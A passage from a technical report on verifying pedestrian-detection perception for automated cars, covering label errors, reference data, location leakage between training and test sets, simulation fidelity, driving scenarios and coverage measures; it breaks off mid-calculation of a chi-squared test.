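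They then shifted the validation labels of one dataset, Argoverse 2, by random errors of similar size. A detector's average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that reflects both misses and false alarms, fell from 30.5 to 26.0. This 4.5-point drop is larger than the detector's original lead of 2.3 points over an earlier detector. The error estimates depend on the fitted paths, not on an independent measurement. The Argoverse 2 sequences were also those with the fastest objects. A pedestrian moves only about 14 centimetres during a scan, so this error matters more for labels of cars and cyclists.

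### A test with 1% of pedestrians unlabelled

Suppose a dataset contains 100,000 pedestrians and 1,000 of them (1%) have no label. The detector misses 100 pedestrians, which is a true miss rate of 0.1%. The result of the test depends on whether the detector and the annotators overlook the same people:

| | Errors are independent | Annotators overlook everyone the detector misses |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled pedestrians | 99,000 | 99,000 |
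| Misses counted in the test | 99 | 0 |
| Measured miss rate | 0.1% | 0% |
| Misses among unlabelled pedestrians | 1 | 100 |
| Detected pedestrians counted as false alarms | 999 | 900 |

If the detector's misses are independent of the missing labels, the measured miss rate is correct, and the missing labels only make the detector appear to raise more false alarms. If every pedestrian the detector misses is also unlabelled, the detector gets a perfect score. By the usual calculation, 99,000 pedestrians without a miss would support a miss rate of one in 33,000, even though the true rate is one in 1,000.

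Most real cases lie in between. If m is the true miss rate, u the unlabelled share and s the share of the detector's misses that fall on unlabelled pedestrians, then

measured miss rate = m(1 − s) / (1 − u)

With s = 0.5, the test gives 0.05%, half the true rate. Engineers cannot calculate s from the test because they don't know which pedestrians are unlabelled. Without further evidence, a perfect score is compatible with any true miss rate up to 1%, even before allowing for chance. The test can support the crossing's limit of one miss in 10,000, whatever the overlap, only if fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000 is unlabelled.

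Reviewers can add missing labels by checking the detector's false alarms for real pedestrians. If the detector and the labellers make independent errors, this finds 999 of the 1,000 unlabelled pedestrians. If they share errors, it finds 900. The 100 pedestrians whom both missed remain unlabelled, so the detector still scores 100% on the enlarged dataset, and the labels appear to have passed an audit.

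### Evidence that labels and detectors share errors

In the 2025 KITTI audit, Penquitt and colleagues tested methods that compare a detector's output with the labels to find suspicious cases. Of 330 missing or badly fitting pedestrian labels, one detector could reveal at most 186 and another 260. When pedestrians of every size were included, up to 66% of the label errors remained hidden, mainly because the detectors had not proposed a box for those people.

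A different and more sensitive detector helps find label errors, but reviewers have to check many proposals. In the 2026 benchmark, checking every unmatched proposal from Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from text descriptions, would have found at least 98% of the known label errors. Reviewers would have checked about 50 to 250 proposals for each error. The known errors were identified using the new labels, which were also incomplete.

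Training can also create shared errors. Penquitt and colleagues compared detectors trained on KITTI with general-purpose ones. On the original labels, RT-DETR, which was trained on KITTI, had an average precision of 78.5, while the general-purpose Grounding DINO had 29.2. On the new labels, RT-DETR fell to 27.3 and Grounding DINO rose to 39.4. A plausible explanation is that RT-DETR had learned which objects KITTI's annotators leave out, and scored higher on the original labels because it left them out as well.

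Automatic labelling increases this risk. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a "data flywheel" in which developers flag a model's mistakes, relabel those recordings and retrain the model, while large offline models produce many of the labels. If the labelling model and the perception function were trained on the same data, they may both miss the same pedestrian in a dark coat, so nobody will flag the recording.

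Cappi and colleagues note that developers commonly recheck labels only where the model performed worst. This removes labelling errors that lowered the model's measured performance, such as a lamp post labelled as a pedestrian, but leaves those that raised it. They recommend that experts check a representative subset, that people rather than programs label ambiguous data, and that developers check the whole workflow of any automatic labelling.

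The experts should label this subset without seeing the existing labels or the detector's output. When Penquitt and colleagues showed annotators a suggested class, the share who chose it rose by about 17 percentage points for kitchen objects in COCO, though not for objects in KITTI. The subset also has to be large. To support the claim that fewer than one in 10,000 pedestrians is unlabelled, experts would have to find about 30,000 pedestrians, all of them already labelled, and even then they may have overlooked some themselves.

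### Reference measurements from other sensors

A person who labels camera images cannot mark a pedestrian who is lost in the glare. To catch such cases, engineers need a reference that doesn't depend on the sensors under test. Hoss and colleagues distinguish the ground truth, a perfect description of the world, from a reference, which only has to come closer to it than the tested system does. They review several sources, which share different weaknesses with the car:

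| Source of the reference | Main advantage | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| People label the car's own recordings | No extra equipment | Cannot mark what the sensors failed to record |
| Better sensors on the same car | Independent check of the sensor hardware | Much the same view, so a van hides the same child |
| Satellite positioning worn by the pedestrian | Accurate to a few centimetres in the open | Only equipped people count, and the backpack changes their appearance |
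| Cameras on buildings or drones | See behind parked vehicles | Trees and bridges block the view, and the data must be aligned with the car's |
| Majority vote of the car's sensors | Cheap enough for a whole fleet | Cannot reveal a pedestrian whom most of the sensors miss |

The right source of reference data depends on the claim being tested. Labels on the car's recordings can be used to test whether the software finds everything visible in those recordings. According to *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019), people labelled the Waymo Open Dataset's lidar data and camera images separately, so engineers can also look for pedestrians who appear in only one set of labels. To test whether the car notices a child behind a van in time, engineers need footage from above or from the other side of the street.

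An independent reference also has errors, which become important when the requirement is strict. Suppose a drone system reports a non-existent pedestrian in one of every 10,000 approaches. Over 30,000 approaches, engineers should expect three such reports, each of which would look like a miss by the car. Even a perfect perception function would then have about a 95% chance of failing a rule that allows no misses. People can review three apparent misses by hand, but it is harder to review 30,000 apparent successes for pedestrians whom both the drone and the car overlooked.

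### Repeated routes

A correctly labelled image is still a poor test if the model was trained on it or on a near copy. A search for identical files does not find near copies such as neighbouring video frames, as *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) points out. *Data Leakage Detection and De-duplication in Large Scale Geospatial Image Datasets* (2023) found an extreme case outside driving, where 93% of the validation images in a mapping competition were also in the training data. Several models reproduced wrong labels from their training data, and the test would count these answers as correct.

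Keeping whole drives together prevents neighbouring frames from being split between the training and evaluation sets, but the same place can still appear in both if a car passes it on different days. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) measured the distance from each validation and test sample to the nearest training sample. In nuScenes, about 80% of the validation samples and 85% of the test samples were within 5 metres, compared with 45% and 42% in Argoverse 2. When the researchers separated the training locations from the evaluation locations, some models that draw road maps from sensor data lost more than 45 points of average precision.

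The effect extends to driving decisions. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, studied NAVSIM, a benchmark for models that plan a car's path directly from sensor data. In NAVSIM, 89.6% of the test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They trained each model twice, once on the original training set and once on a set from separate places, and compared both versions on 7,941 scenes that were in neither set. Three sensor-based models scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower, on a 100-point scale, when trained on the set from separate places. A model without sensors, which cannot recognise a place, scored 1.5 points lower.

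For the model with the largest loss, the difference was 6.9 points where a training drive had passed the same spot in the same direction and 0.7 points elsewhere. Models trained on the original set also predicted roads that were not visible in any camera image. These results are strong evidence that the models had memorized locations.

A pedestrian detector can memorise less about a crossing than a mapping model can, because pedestrians move. It could still learn that a particular statue or advertising poster is not a person, and then raise fewer false alarms there than at a new crossing. The requirement to use crossings absent from the training data keeps this from distorting the verification results, and engineers can check that it is met by comparing the coordinates of the training and verification recordings.

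### Condition tags made by a model

Coverage counts also depend on tags such as "rain" or "night". Few teams can tag millions of recordings by hand. Abbaspour and colleagues include automated data selection with vision-language models, which process both images and text, as a step in a modern data pipeline.

Suppose a model correctly tags 95% of approaches on rainy nights and wrongly applies the tag to 2% of other approaches. In a representative set of 30,000 approaches, 3,000 take place on rainy nights. The model tags 2,850 of them and 540 others, so about 16% of the tags are wrong. The share of wrong tags is much higher for rare conditions. If low sun occurs in one approach out of 1,000, the same error rates produce about 628 tags, of which only 28 or 29 are correct. A coverage report based on these tags would show about 628 low-sun recordings, although the dataset contains only 30.

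Tagging errors can also depend on how difficult an image is. If glare hides both the wet asphalt and the pedestrian, the tagging model may tag the scene as a dry night. The detector's misses then count towards dry nights, and it appears to perform better in the rain than it does.

Some tags don't require an image. Engineers can calculate the sun's height and direction from the time and the car's position, and they can record the state of the windscreen wipers and the rain sensor's readings. For other conditions, people have to check a random sample of tagged recordings to estimate how many tags are wrong, and a random sample of untagged recordings to estimate how many cases the model missed.

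### How simulated sensor data are made

Simulation avoids many of these problems because engineers know exactly where they placed every pedestrian. They can have a child run out from behind a van without endangering anyone, and label the child even when only a shoe is visible. They can also change one condition at a time to find out what caused a miss. Abbaspour and colleagues describe Adver-City, a dataset that recreates dangerous road layouts from accident reports in a driving simulator and adds glare and heavy fog. Waiting for enough real recordings of such cases would be slow, and staging them with real people would be unacceptable.

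A conventional simulator starts with a three-dimensional model of the street. For the camera, it calculates how light reaches each pixel, then adds the effects of the lens, exposure and electronic noise. For lidar, it follows each laser pulse to the first surface and calculates how much light returns, which depends on the material and the angle. Radar is harder to simulate because metal surfaces reflect the waves like mirrors, and echoes that have bounced several times can strengthen or cancel one another. Some simulators skip these calculations and generate a list of detected objects, which engineers cannot use to test software that processes raw radar signals.

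Neural reconstruction builds a digital scene from real recordings. A program adjusts the scene, often made of millions of small translucent blobs called Gaussian splats, until images rendered from it match the recorded ones. Engineers can then move the camera or add a pedestrian. The method is most reliable near the recorded path, because the recordings contain little information about hidden surfaces, such as the far side of a parked van. According to Poh and colleagues, reconstructing each scene for the second version of the NAVSIM benchmark takes about one to two hours.

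Generative world models, such as Nvidia's Cosmos, produce new video from learned patterns. They can create a wide variety of scenes, but the labels are less exact. A request for "a child behind a van" does not guarantee that the video contains a child or specify which pixels the child occupies, so someone has to label the video.

### Comparing simulation with reality

To measure how simulated sensor data differs from real data, engineers can record a real scene and simulate a copy with the same street, light, pedestrian and sensor positions. They might then compare the image noise, the number of lidar points on the pedestrian and the strength of the radar echo. This can expose faults in the simulator, but it does not show which differences affect the neural network's output.

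Engineers therefore also run the same detector on both the real scenes and their simulated copies. Suppose it misses a pedestrian in 100 of 10,000 real scenes and in 100 of the simulated copies, but only 10 of these misses occur in matching scenes. The simulation has then reproduced only 10% of the real misses, even though the miss rates are identical and the results agree in 98.2% of the pairs. Engineers who used it to look for dangerous situations would mostly find scenes in which the detector does not miss the real pedestrian.

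A third comparison concerns the final decision, such as whether and when the car brakes. A box that is 5 centimetres too wide may not affect this decision, but if a detection comes 0.2 seconds later, a car at 50 km/h travels another 2.8 metres before it can respond.

Experiments on NAVSIM show how conclusions can change with the type of test data. Löwens and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from a planning model's training data and found no loss on a benchmark that consists partly of re-rendered scenes. They concluded that memorised locations were unlikely to explain good driving scores. Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment on recorded scenes with two other models, which lost 10.8 and 10.6 points in Pittsburgh but less than one point in other cities. A model without sensor input lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh. The two studies used different models and viewpoints, so comparing them does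 not prove that the rendering hid the effect. A better test would run the same model on each recorded scene and on a rendering of it from the same viewpoint.

Artificial faults can also be easier to find than real ones. Methods for detecting label errors did well in earlier studies, which mostly used errors that researchers had inserted. Penquitt and colleagues tested three published methods on the real errors in KITTI and measured F1 scores of only 23% to 37%. The F1 score combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that are correct. Simply ranking the unmatched detections by the detector's confidence reached 59%.

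### When simulated results count

A real miss either also occurs in the simulated copy or it does not. This gives a simple limit:

real miss rate ≤ simulated miss rate + rate of real misses that the simulation fails to reproduce

Suppose the perception function completes 30,000 simulated approaches without a miss. This supports a simulated miss rate of one in 10,000. The engineers also have 3,000 real approaches with simulated copies, and the function never missed the real pedestrian while detecting the simulated one. This supports a rate of one in 1,000 for the second term. Together, the tests support a real miss rate of about one in 900. A million more simulated approaches would reduce only the first term.

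To reach one in 10,000 this way, engineers would need at least 30,000 real approaches with simulated copies, which would be enough to test the requirement directly. To claim more from fewer pairs, they have to argue that the simulator is equally accurate in situations they haven't paired. They can strengthen this argument by checking the simulator on pairs that they did not use to tune it and that cover the light, weather and distances for which they want to use it. They should also use a different simulator from the one that produced any training images, because the perception function may have learned that simulator's peculiarities.

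Pairs are hardest to obtain for the rare and dangerous cases that make simulation attractive. Engineers can stage some of these cases on a proving ground with a child-sized dummy, but Hoss and colleagues caution that each test takes a lot of effort and may lack realism, for example when sprinklers imitate rain.

A failure in simulation needs much less preparation to be useful. If the function misses a simulated child in low sun, engineers can try to reproduce the scene with a dummy, and a single miss in the real test is enough to confirm the weakness.

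## Building the dataset from driving scenarios

Before engineers can simulate or stage a dangerous situation, they have to describe how it develops. They do this with scenarios, which can record, for example, that a pedestrian waited at the kerb for two seconds, let one car pass and then stepped out in front of the next. A row in a table of conditions, such as "night, rain, wet road, adult", can describe a single image but not this sequence. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen et al., 2025) uses the standard definitions, in which a scene is a snapshot of the surroundings and everyone in them, and a scenario is the development from one scene to the next.

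### From a sentence to fixed values

Neurohr and colleagues trace the usual three levels of detail to earlier work by Menzel and colleagues. A functional scenario is a description in words, which experts use when they discuss hazards. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each one a range, sometimes with a probability distribution. A concrete scenario fixes every parameter at one value, so that a simulator can run it. A cut-in on a motorway might look like this at the three levels:

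| Level | Description of the cut-in |
|---|---|
| Functional | A slower car in the next lane moves into the automated car's lane, a short distance ahead |
| Logical | Automated car at 80 to 130 km/h; other car 0 to 40 km/h slower; gap of 10 to 60 metres when it crosses the lane marking; lane change lasting 3 to 7 seconds |
| Concrete | Automated car at 110 km/h; other car at 90 km/h; gap of 25 metres; lane change lasting 4 seconds |

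In the concrete scenario, the automated car closes the gap at 5.6 metres per second and would hit the other car after 4.5 seconds. If it reacts within one second, gentle braking at 0.8 m/s² is enough. The logical scenario also includes cases that no car could handle. At the dangerous end of its ranges, with a gap of 10 metres and a speed difference of 40 km/h, the collision would come after 0.9 seconds. A car that reacts within half a second would have to brake at about 14 m/s², which ordinary tyres cannot do even on dry asphalt.

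It also includes far more cases than anyone would stage on a test track. These four ranges alone give 533,205 concrete scenarios when values are limited to whole kilometres per hour, metres and seconds.

Neurohr and colleagues point out that "concrete scenario" can mean either the starting conditions that a tester fixes in advance or the full sequence of scenes that results. After a software update, the same starting conditions can lead to a different sequence. A verification dataset for perception can contain only finished sequences, because only those have sensor signals.

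A more recent type, the abstract scenario, defines a sequence by rules, for example that the other car is first in the next lane and later ahead in the same lane. A program can use these rules to generate new scenarios or find matching ones in recordings. OpenSCENARIO, a family of standard formats from the industry body ASAM, now has versions for concrete, logical and abstract scenarios.

### Expert knowledge and recorded driving

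Experts can write scenarios before anyone has recorded a drive. They combine road layouts with possible manoeuvres, or work from accident reports and regulations. The German research project PEGASUS used logical scenarios to divide a continuous test space into manageable parts, as *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* explains. Experts can include a dangerous manoeuvre that is missing from every recording, but they have to guess which parameter values are realistic.

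Recorded driving supplies those values. Engineers typically extract scenarios in five steps:

1. They turn the recordings into trajectories, which give the position and speed of every road user over time.
2. A program identifies simple activities, such as keeping a lane, changing lane or braking.
3. It searches for combinations that define a category. In a cut-in, the recording car keeps its lane while another car changes lane and becomes the vehicle ahead.
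4. It adds tags, such as "truck" or "vehicle on the left".
5. It measures the parameters, such as the gap and the speed difference.

Measurements from a few thousand cut-ins give a realistic range and distribution for each parameter of the logical scenario. Testers then draw concrete scenarios from these distributions. They run these scenarios in a simulator, stage them on a proving ground or look for recordings that match them.

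If a test car makes the recordings and both its perception function and the labels miss a pedestrian, the data contain no trajectory for that pedestrian, so no program can extract a scenario about them.

Both sources also rely on the number of relevant situations being limited. Neurohr (2023), in a presentation for VVM, another German project, states this explicitly for the analysis of what makes traffic dangerous. The method assumes that the relevant phenomena are manageable in number and leave traces. Hard braking shows up in the trajectories, for example, but low sun that almost hid a pedestrian does not if the car happened to stop for a red light.

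### Two coverage questions

De Gelder and colleagues ask separately whether the scenarios cover the ODD and whether they cover the recorded data, because a database can have gaps of either kind. A team that drove only by day can extract every event from its recordings and still have no night scenarios. Another team may have recordings from every part of the ODD but no category for cyclists, so the cyclists it recorded never enter the database.

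For the ODD, they pair every tag with every scenario category and require n examples of each pair:

tag coverage = Σ min(n, N) / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

N is the number of scenarios in the category that have the tag. Examples beyond n add nothing, as in the capped counts for condition tables.

The other three measures concern the recorded data. Time coverage checks whether at least one scenario is in progress at each recorded instant:

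time coverage = Σ min(n, M) / (n × number of instants)

M is the number of scenarios in progress at that instant, and n is normally 1. A higher n is used to check for parallel events, such as one car braking ahead while another overtakes.

Actor coverage looks at individual road users, and the team decides which ones are relevant:

actor coverage = relevant road users in at least one scenario / all relevant road users

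At the crossing, anyone who comes within 30 metres of the car might count as relevant. Suppose a woman is within that distance for ten seconds but appears in a scenario only for the four seconds in which she crosses. Actor coverage counts her in full. The fourth measure, actor-over-time coverage, averages the share of each person's relevant time that a scenario covers, and her share is 40%. The six seconds she spends at the kerb may matter more, because the car should detect her before she moves.

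### The highD experiment

De Gelder and colleagues tried the measures on highD, a dataset of more than 40,000 kilometres of driving that drones filmed at six places on German motorways. They treated each vehicle in turn as the automated car and assumed it could see all vehicles within 100 metres. This gave 109,986 short drives. A program found 237,497 scenarios in ten categories, including 102,308 cases of following a car at steady speed, 2,992 cut-ins and 819 merges into an occupied lane.

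Some of the 237,497 scenarios describe the same event. When one car passes another, the faster car's drive yields an "overtaking" scenario and the slower car's drive yields an "overtaken" one, so the counts for these two categories are close (38,147 and 40,307).

The 18 tags described the type, position, relative speed and movement of the surrounding vehicles. Every tag occurred at least ten times in every category, so tag coverage was 100% for n = 10. The rarest pair of tag and category had 12 examples. For n = 100, the published counts give a coverage of 96.6%, because nine of the 180 pairs have fewer than 100 examples. All nine involve a vehicle directly alongside or changing lane.

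Despite this result, about 25% of the recorded instants belonged to no scenario. At those moments, no other vehicle matched any of the ten descriptions, or there was no other vehicle at all. De Gelder and colleagues note that one more category, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle", would raise time coverage from 75% to 100%. ("Ego vehicle" is the usual term for the car under test.)

The new category is reasonable for an empty motorway lane, but it would also cover a moment when a tyre lies in the lane, without recording the tyre. De Gelder and colleagues give a simpler example, in which two categories, "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road", yield 100% for any drive. The figure is informative only if the categories are narrow enough to distinguish important situations.

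Extraction errors also distort time coverage. Falsely detected cut-ins raise it, and missed cut-ins lower it.

Actor coverage revealed gaps that the category "no leading vehicle" would have hidden. Coverage of vehicles ahead in the same lane reached 100% only within 10 metres. At 15 metres, some vehicles in traffic jams were not covered because they were driving in front of the leading vehicle and had no role in any category. Vehicles two lanes away had no role either.

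Adding categories fills such gaps but makes full tag coverage harder to achieve, because each new category needs examples of every tag. Some combinations of category and tag hardly exist, such as a cut-in on a single-lane road. De Gelder and colleagues leave the choice of suitable target values to future work.

Pairing each tag with a category also does not account for combinations of tags, such as a truck on the left that is braking. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) defines features in formal logic and arranges them in a tree. A program can then compare the tree with recorded drives and list the missing scenarios and combinations.

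### Tagging scenes with a neural network

Writing a separate rule for each of dozens of categories is laborious. In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise 68 types of traffic conflict, such as turning across another vehicle's path. The types come from a large US study of human driving. The autonomous-vehicle company Nuro supplied 90,000 clips from its fleet, each 5 to 15 seconds long.

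They took 10,000 labelled clips and fine-tuned a vision-language model on 8,000 of them. This model labelled the other 80,000 clips. SCOUT, a much smaller network, learned to reproduce those labels from features that the car's perception software had already computed. On the 2,000 remaining clips with original labels, the two models performed as follows, averaged across conflict categories:

| | Correct share of tags | Share of conflicts found | F1 score | Time per clip |
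|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model | 86% | 82% | 0.84 | 69.4 seconds |
| SCOUT | 82% | 79% | 0.80 | 7.3 seconds |

A human annotator needs 10 to 15 minutes per clip, so SCOUT makes it practical to search a large archive. Its accuracy is less certain than the table suggests. Yildiz and colleagues call the original labels human, but a mostly automated program produced them, so the scores measure agreement with that program. Two other published figures for the vision-language model also seem inconsistent. It matched all labels in 76.2% of clips and 84.5% of individual labels overall. If both figures cover all 68 types, the model got an average of about 44 labels wrong in each remaining clip, which is hard to reconcile with its F1 score.

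A greater concern for a verification dataset is that SCOUT's input comes from the perception software. If the software misses a motorcycle, its features may contain no trace of the motorcycle, in which case SCOUT cannot tag the conflict. Clip selection has a similar weakness. It relies on onboard data such as sudden deceleration, so it can miss cases where the car did not brake because it failed to detect a pedestrian.

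### Searching for critical cases

Most of the 533,205 cut-ins above are easy, so engineers can save effort by looking for the critical ones. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021), a review of 86 papers, defines critical scenarios as those with a potential risk of harm that developers need to consider explicitly. According to the review, a triggering condition such as glare leads to harm only if it coincides with a critical traffic situation, such as a short gap between vehicles. Glare that hides a distant car for one frame usually does no damage, because the tracking software makes up for the missed detection.

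In a typical search, a program simulates a few dozen random cut-ins and measures how close each comes to a collision, for example by the shortest time to collision. It keeps the most dangerous ones and builds new cut-ins from them, taking the gap from one and the speed difference from another. It simulates these and repeats the process. After a few hundred runs, most of the cases it tests are dangerous.

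However, the dangerous cases may lie in separate regions. Cut-ins with short gaps are an obvious one. Another might be very slow lane changes, in which the perception function assigns the other car to the wrong lane for too long. A search that starts near short gaps may never reach the slow lane changes. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) concludes that if a search misses such a region entirely, developers can no longer claim to have tested all critical versions of the logical scenario. Restarting the search from different points, with different step sizes, reduces this risk, but the result still depends on the simulator.

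Birkemeyer, Fuchs and colleagues describe the same difficulty as a choice between exploring the space of scenarios and concentrating on known weak spots. Broad exploration covers many familiar cases but can miss rare ones, while a focused search finds more faults in a less varied set of scenarios. ISO 21448 requires scenario-based testing, but they note that it suggests no practical way to do it efficiently. They use fixed combinations of some properties and sample the remaining parameters.

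A search also produces dangerous cases far more often than they occur in traffic, so the share of failures among them is not the failure rate on the road unless engineers reweight the results.

### Testing the parts separately

In 2017, Christian Amersbach and Hermann Winner of the Technical University of Darmstadt proposed a different way to reduce testing, called functional decomposition. They divided automated driving into steps, from receiving information, through perception and decision, to action, and tested each step only against the parameters that affect it.

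Suppose a cut-in has ten parameters with five values each, which gives 5¹⁰ or about 9.8 million combinations. Suppose also that six parameters, such as light, rain and the colour of the other car, affect perception and five affect the driving decision, with the gap belonging to both groups. Testing perception and the driving decision separately then requires only 5⁶ + 5⁵ = 18,750 combinations.

This approach is attractive for a perception dataset because it gives perception its own pass criterion, such as the requirement that a pedestrian must be on the object list at 30 metres. Engineers can test this requirement on recorded signals because it doesn't require simulating braking.

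The saving from testing perception and planning separately depends on a complete description of what passes from one to the other. If the planning tests assume that perception reports every car immediately, a detection that comes 0.3 seconds late may still pass the perception test but leave the planner too little time. The separate tests must therefore specify the largest delay and position error that the planner can tolerate. It is not obvious where to divide an end-to-end system for such tests.

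### Hungar's coverage guarantee

It is unclear when a search for critical cases has found enough of them. In *Scenario Space Exploration with Guaranteed Criticality Coverage*, Hungar tries to derive a stopping point from assumptions about how the system works internally and how to express the safety of a traffic situation mathematically. From these he derives a criterion for when a limited selection of concrete scenarios is sufficient, and a procedure that explores scenarios until it meets the criterion.

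Assumptions can replace tests. As a simplified example, suppose engineers know that changing the initial gap between the cars by one metre changes the smallest distance between them by at most half a metre. They simulate gaps from 10 to 60 metres in two-metre steps, and the cars never come closer than one metre. Every untested gap in that range is within one metre of a tested one, so the cars stay at least half a metre apart there too. The 26 simulations therefore cover every gap in that range, with the other parameters held fixed.

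A planner that follows a written distance rule may satisfy such an assumption between the points where it switches manoeuvres. Engineers who know these points can test on both sides of each.

A learned perception function generally has no known comparable limit, since even an invisible change to an image can alter the result. For example, a detector could miss the other car at gaps between 30.5 and 31 metres, where the car's white side merges with a white lorry behind it. Simulations at 30 and 32 metres would not reveal the fault. The detector also receives an image rather than the gap itself, and the same gap can produce countless images.

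The assumption about measuring safety is easier to accept for a cut-in, where distance or time to collision is a sensible measure. But neither measure shows that the system overlooked a pedestrian if the car stops for another reason. Hungar was still working out, implementing and testing the method when he described it. Its guarantee does not cover errors in the simulator.

### Unfair failures and lucky passes

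A more basic objection is that many scenario tests give the wrong result. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes false rejection, where a car fails a test that no car could pass, from false acceptance, where a car passes without having to do anything. The cut-in at 10 metres with a 40 km/h speed difference risks false rejection. The cut-in at 60 metres with no speed difference allows false acceptance, because a car that ignores the other vehicle also passes.

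They found false rejection to be common. In one earlier study with randomly placed vehicles driving at constant speed, the other vehicles caused all 1,109 accidents. A manual analysis of another tool's results attributed 151 of 192 accidents to the other vehicles. Failures can also be repetitive. Only four of the 52 accidents that a third tool produced were distinct.

Li and colleagues propose tests in which the automated car must give way, the other vehicles obey the rules, and the values are set just inside the limit of what the automated car can manage. Suppose the automated car is 20 metres from a merge, drives at 10 metres per second and can accelerate at 2 m/s². It can reach the merge in 1.71 seconds. Another car approaching at 50 km/h covers 23.7 metres in that time. If the other car is closer to the merge than that, the automated car has to wait. If it is more than 27.8 metres away,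 the automated car gets there first without changing speed. If the vehicles' lengths are ignored, only distances between these two values test whether the automated car can merge by accelerating.

Testing near the limit saves effort only if a car that passes a hard test also passes easier ones, a property Li and colleagues call rationality. They also require determinacy, meaning that if a car completes a manoeuvre from its starting point, it would behave consistently in a test that began at any later point of the same manoeuvre.

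Li and colleagues tested eight openly available driving systems in four kinds of traffic situation. Five systems, including all four end-to-end ones, sometimes failed an easier test after passing a harder one, at rates of 1.7% to 7.3% in the affected situations. One end-to-end system merged ahead of a car 35 metres away but waited when a second car followed at 45 metres, although the second car should have made no difference. They conclude that the state of the art cannot provide strong enough guarantees, and recommend designing systems to be rational and determinate from the start.

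The experiment covers open systems in a few simulated situations, so it does not give failure rates for commercial cars. It is still good evidence against assuming rationality without testing for it.

Their definition of a fair test is more debatable. It excludes vehicles that break traffic rules, whereas Zhang and colleagues expect an automated car to tolerate some misbehaviour by others. They concede that the boundary is vague. Who is to blame hardly matters when testing perception. If a child runs into the road and no car could stop in time, the collision is little evidence about the planner, but the recording can still show whether the perception function detected the child.

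A car approaching the merge from further away gives the planner more time, so Li and colleagues rank the test as easier. But the car is harder to detect because it fills fewer pixels and returns fewer lidar points. A ranking by speed and distance therefore cannot identify the hardest tests for perception.

### The missing light and materials

Most scenario descriptions record movements. The standard definition of a scene includes the environment, and Neurohr and colleagues deliberately leave its contents open. However, their worked example describes each scene with only four numbers, two for position and two for velocity. The highD tags do not cover light, weather, paint or reflections. De Gelder and colleagues do suggest further tags for weather and lighting, so their measures do not require leaving such conditions out.

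Two recordings of the cut-in count as the same concrete scenario if the speeds, gap and duration match, even if the other vehicle is a white van against a bright sky in one and a dark grey saloon on a wet road at night in the other. A planner that receives a correct object list can treat them alike, but the camera images are very different, and the radar and lidar face different disturbances.

The highD scenarios also contain no signals from sensors on a car, because drones filmed them from above. Engineers therefore could not run the automated car's perception function on any of the 237,497 scenarios as recorded. They would first have to reproduce the scenarios with suitable sensors or simulate the signals.

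Scenarios still matter for perception because the function has to track people over time. When a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, the function has only a few frames to confirm the detection, far fewer than when a pedestrian walks along an open pavement. A table of single images does not show this difference.

Engineers can combine the two descriptions by treating the scenario as another dimension of the condition table. Suppose they define ten scenarios for the crossing and add them to the Bosch table, which has 27 values. If every combination is possible, the new dimension adds 10 × 27 = 270 pairs. Pairwise coverage then needs at least 50 records instead of 20, because each of the ten scenarios must occur with each of the five street conditions. Each record must contain the full sequence of sensor signals, not just the trajectories.

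## Matching the mix of conditions met in operation

A dataset can contain every pair of scenario and street condition and still give a misleading miss rate, because the rate also depends on how often each condition occurs in the dataset. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* illustrates this with a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who picks 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while a tester who picks 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, and with that mix the accuracy is 90.7%. Both testers ran the program correctly, but they lacked a target distribution, which is a list of conditions with the share of operation that engineers expect each one to have.

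### Where the target distribution comes from

Stefani and colleagues rank the possible sources for the target distribution of each ODD parameter. Developers use representative data from real operation if available, and otherwise data from a representative simulation. If they have neither, they look for a physical argument. For example, if a simulator records an encounter between two aircraft at a fixed rate until they are closest, every value of the remaining time appears about equally often, so the target distribution is uniform. The last resort is expert judgement or an existing standard. A parameter without any of these sources stays marked as undefined, and developers document the reason for every choice.

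For road traffic, *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* suggests using traffic surveys and weather archives. These records rarely measure exactly what the requirement covers. A weather station records hours of rain, but the crossing requirement covers approaches to an occupied crossing. If it rains 20% of the time and rain halves the number of occupied crossings, only 11% of the relevant approaches happen in rain.

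Experts' statements, such as "most trips take place by day", have to be turned into numbers and combined with whatever field data exist. The Warwick University team behind the paper does this with the formula

estimated share = (s × y + k) / (s + n)

where y is the share the experts expect, k is how often the condition occurred in n field observations, and s is the number of observations the experts' opinion is worth. Suppose experts expect 10% of approaches to take place on rainy nights, and a log of 100 approaches contains six. If s lies between 5 and 20, the estimate lies between 6.2% and 6.7%. This narrow range reflects only the doubt about how much weight the experts deserve. Six cases in 100 are compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 2% to 13%.

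The team's example also shows why the field data must be separate from the dataset under test. They compared 1,600 synthetic scenarios with a target using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. The distance was 0.0011, 0.0023 and 0.0045 for s = 5, 10 and 20, and they called the scenarios highly representative. But the distances are almost proportional to s, so they would vanish if the experts' opinion had no weight, because the same counts serve as both the dataset and the field data. The team acknowledges that both often come from the same limited source in practice, which can hide shared biases.

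### Three measures of mismatch

Once engineers have a target, they can sort the dataset into bins and compare the shares. Here is an invented set of 200 approaches to the crossing:

| Light | Target share | Expected approaches | Approaches in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 50% | 100 | 110 |
| Dusk | 20% | 40 | 44 |
| Night | 30% | 60 | 46 |

The chi-squared test adds up the squared differences, each divided by the expected number:

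χ² = 10²/100 + 4²/40 + 14²/60 = 1 + 0.4 + 3.27 = 4.67

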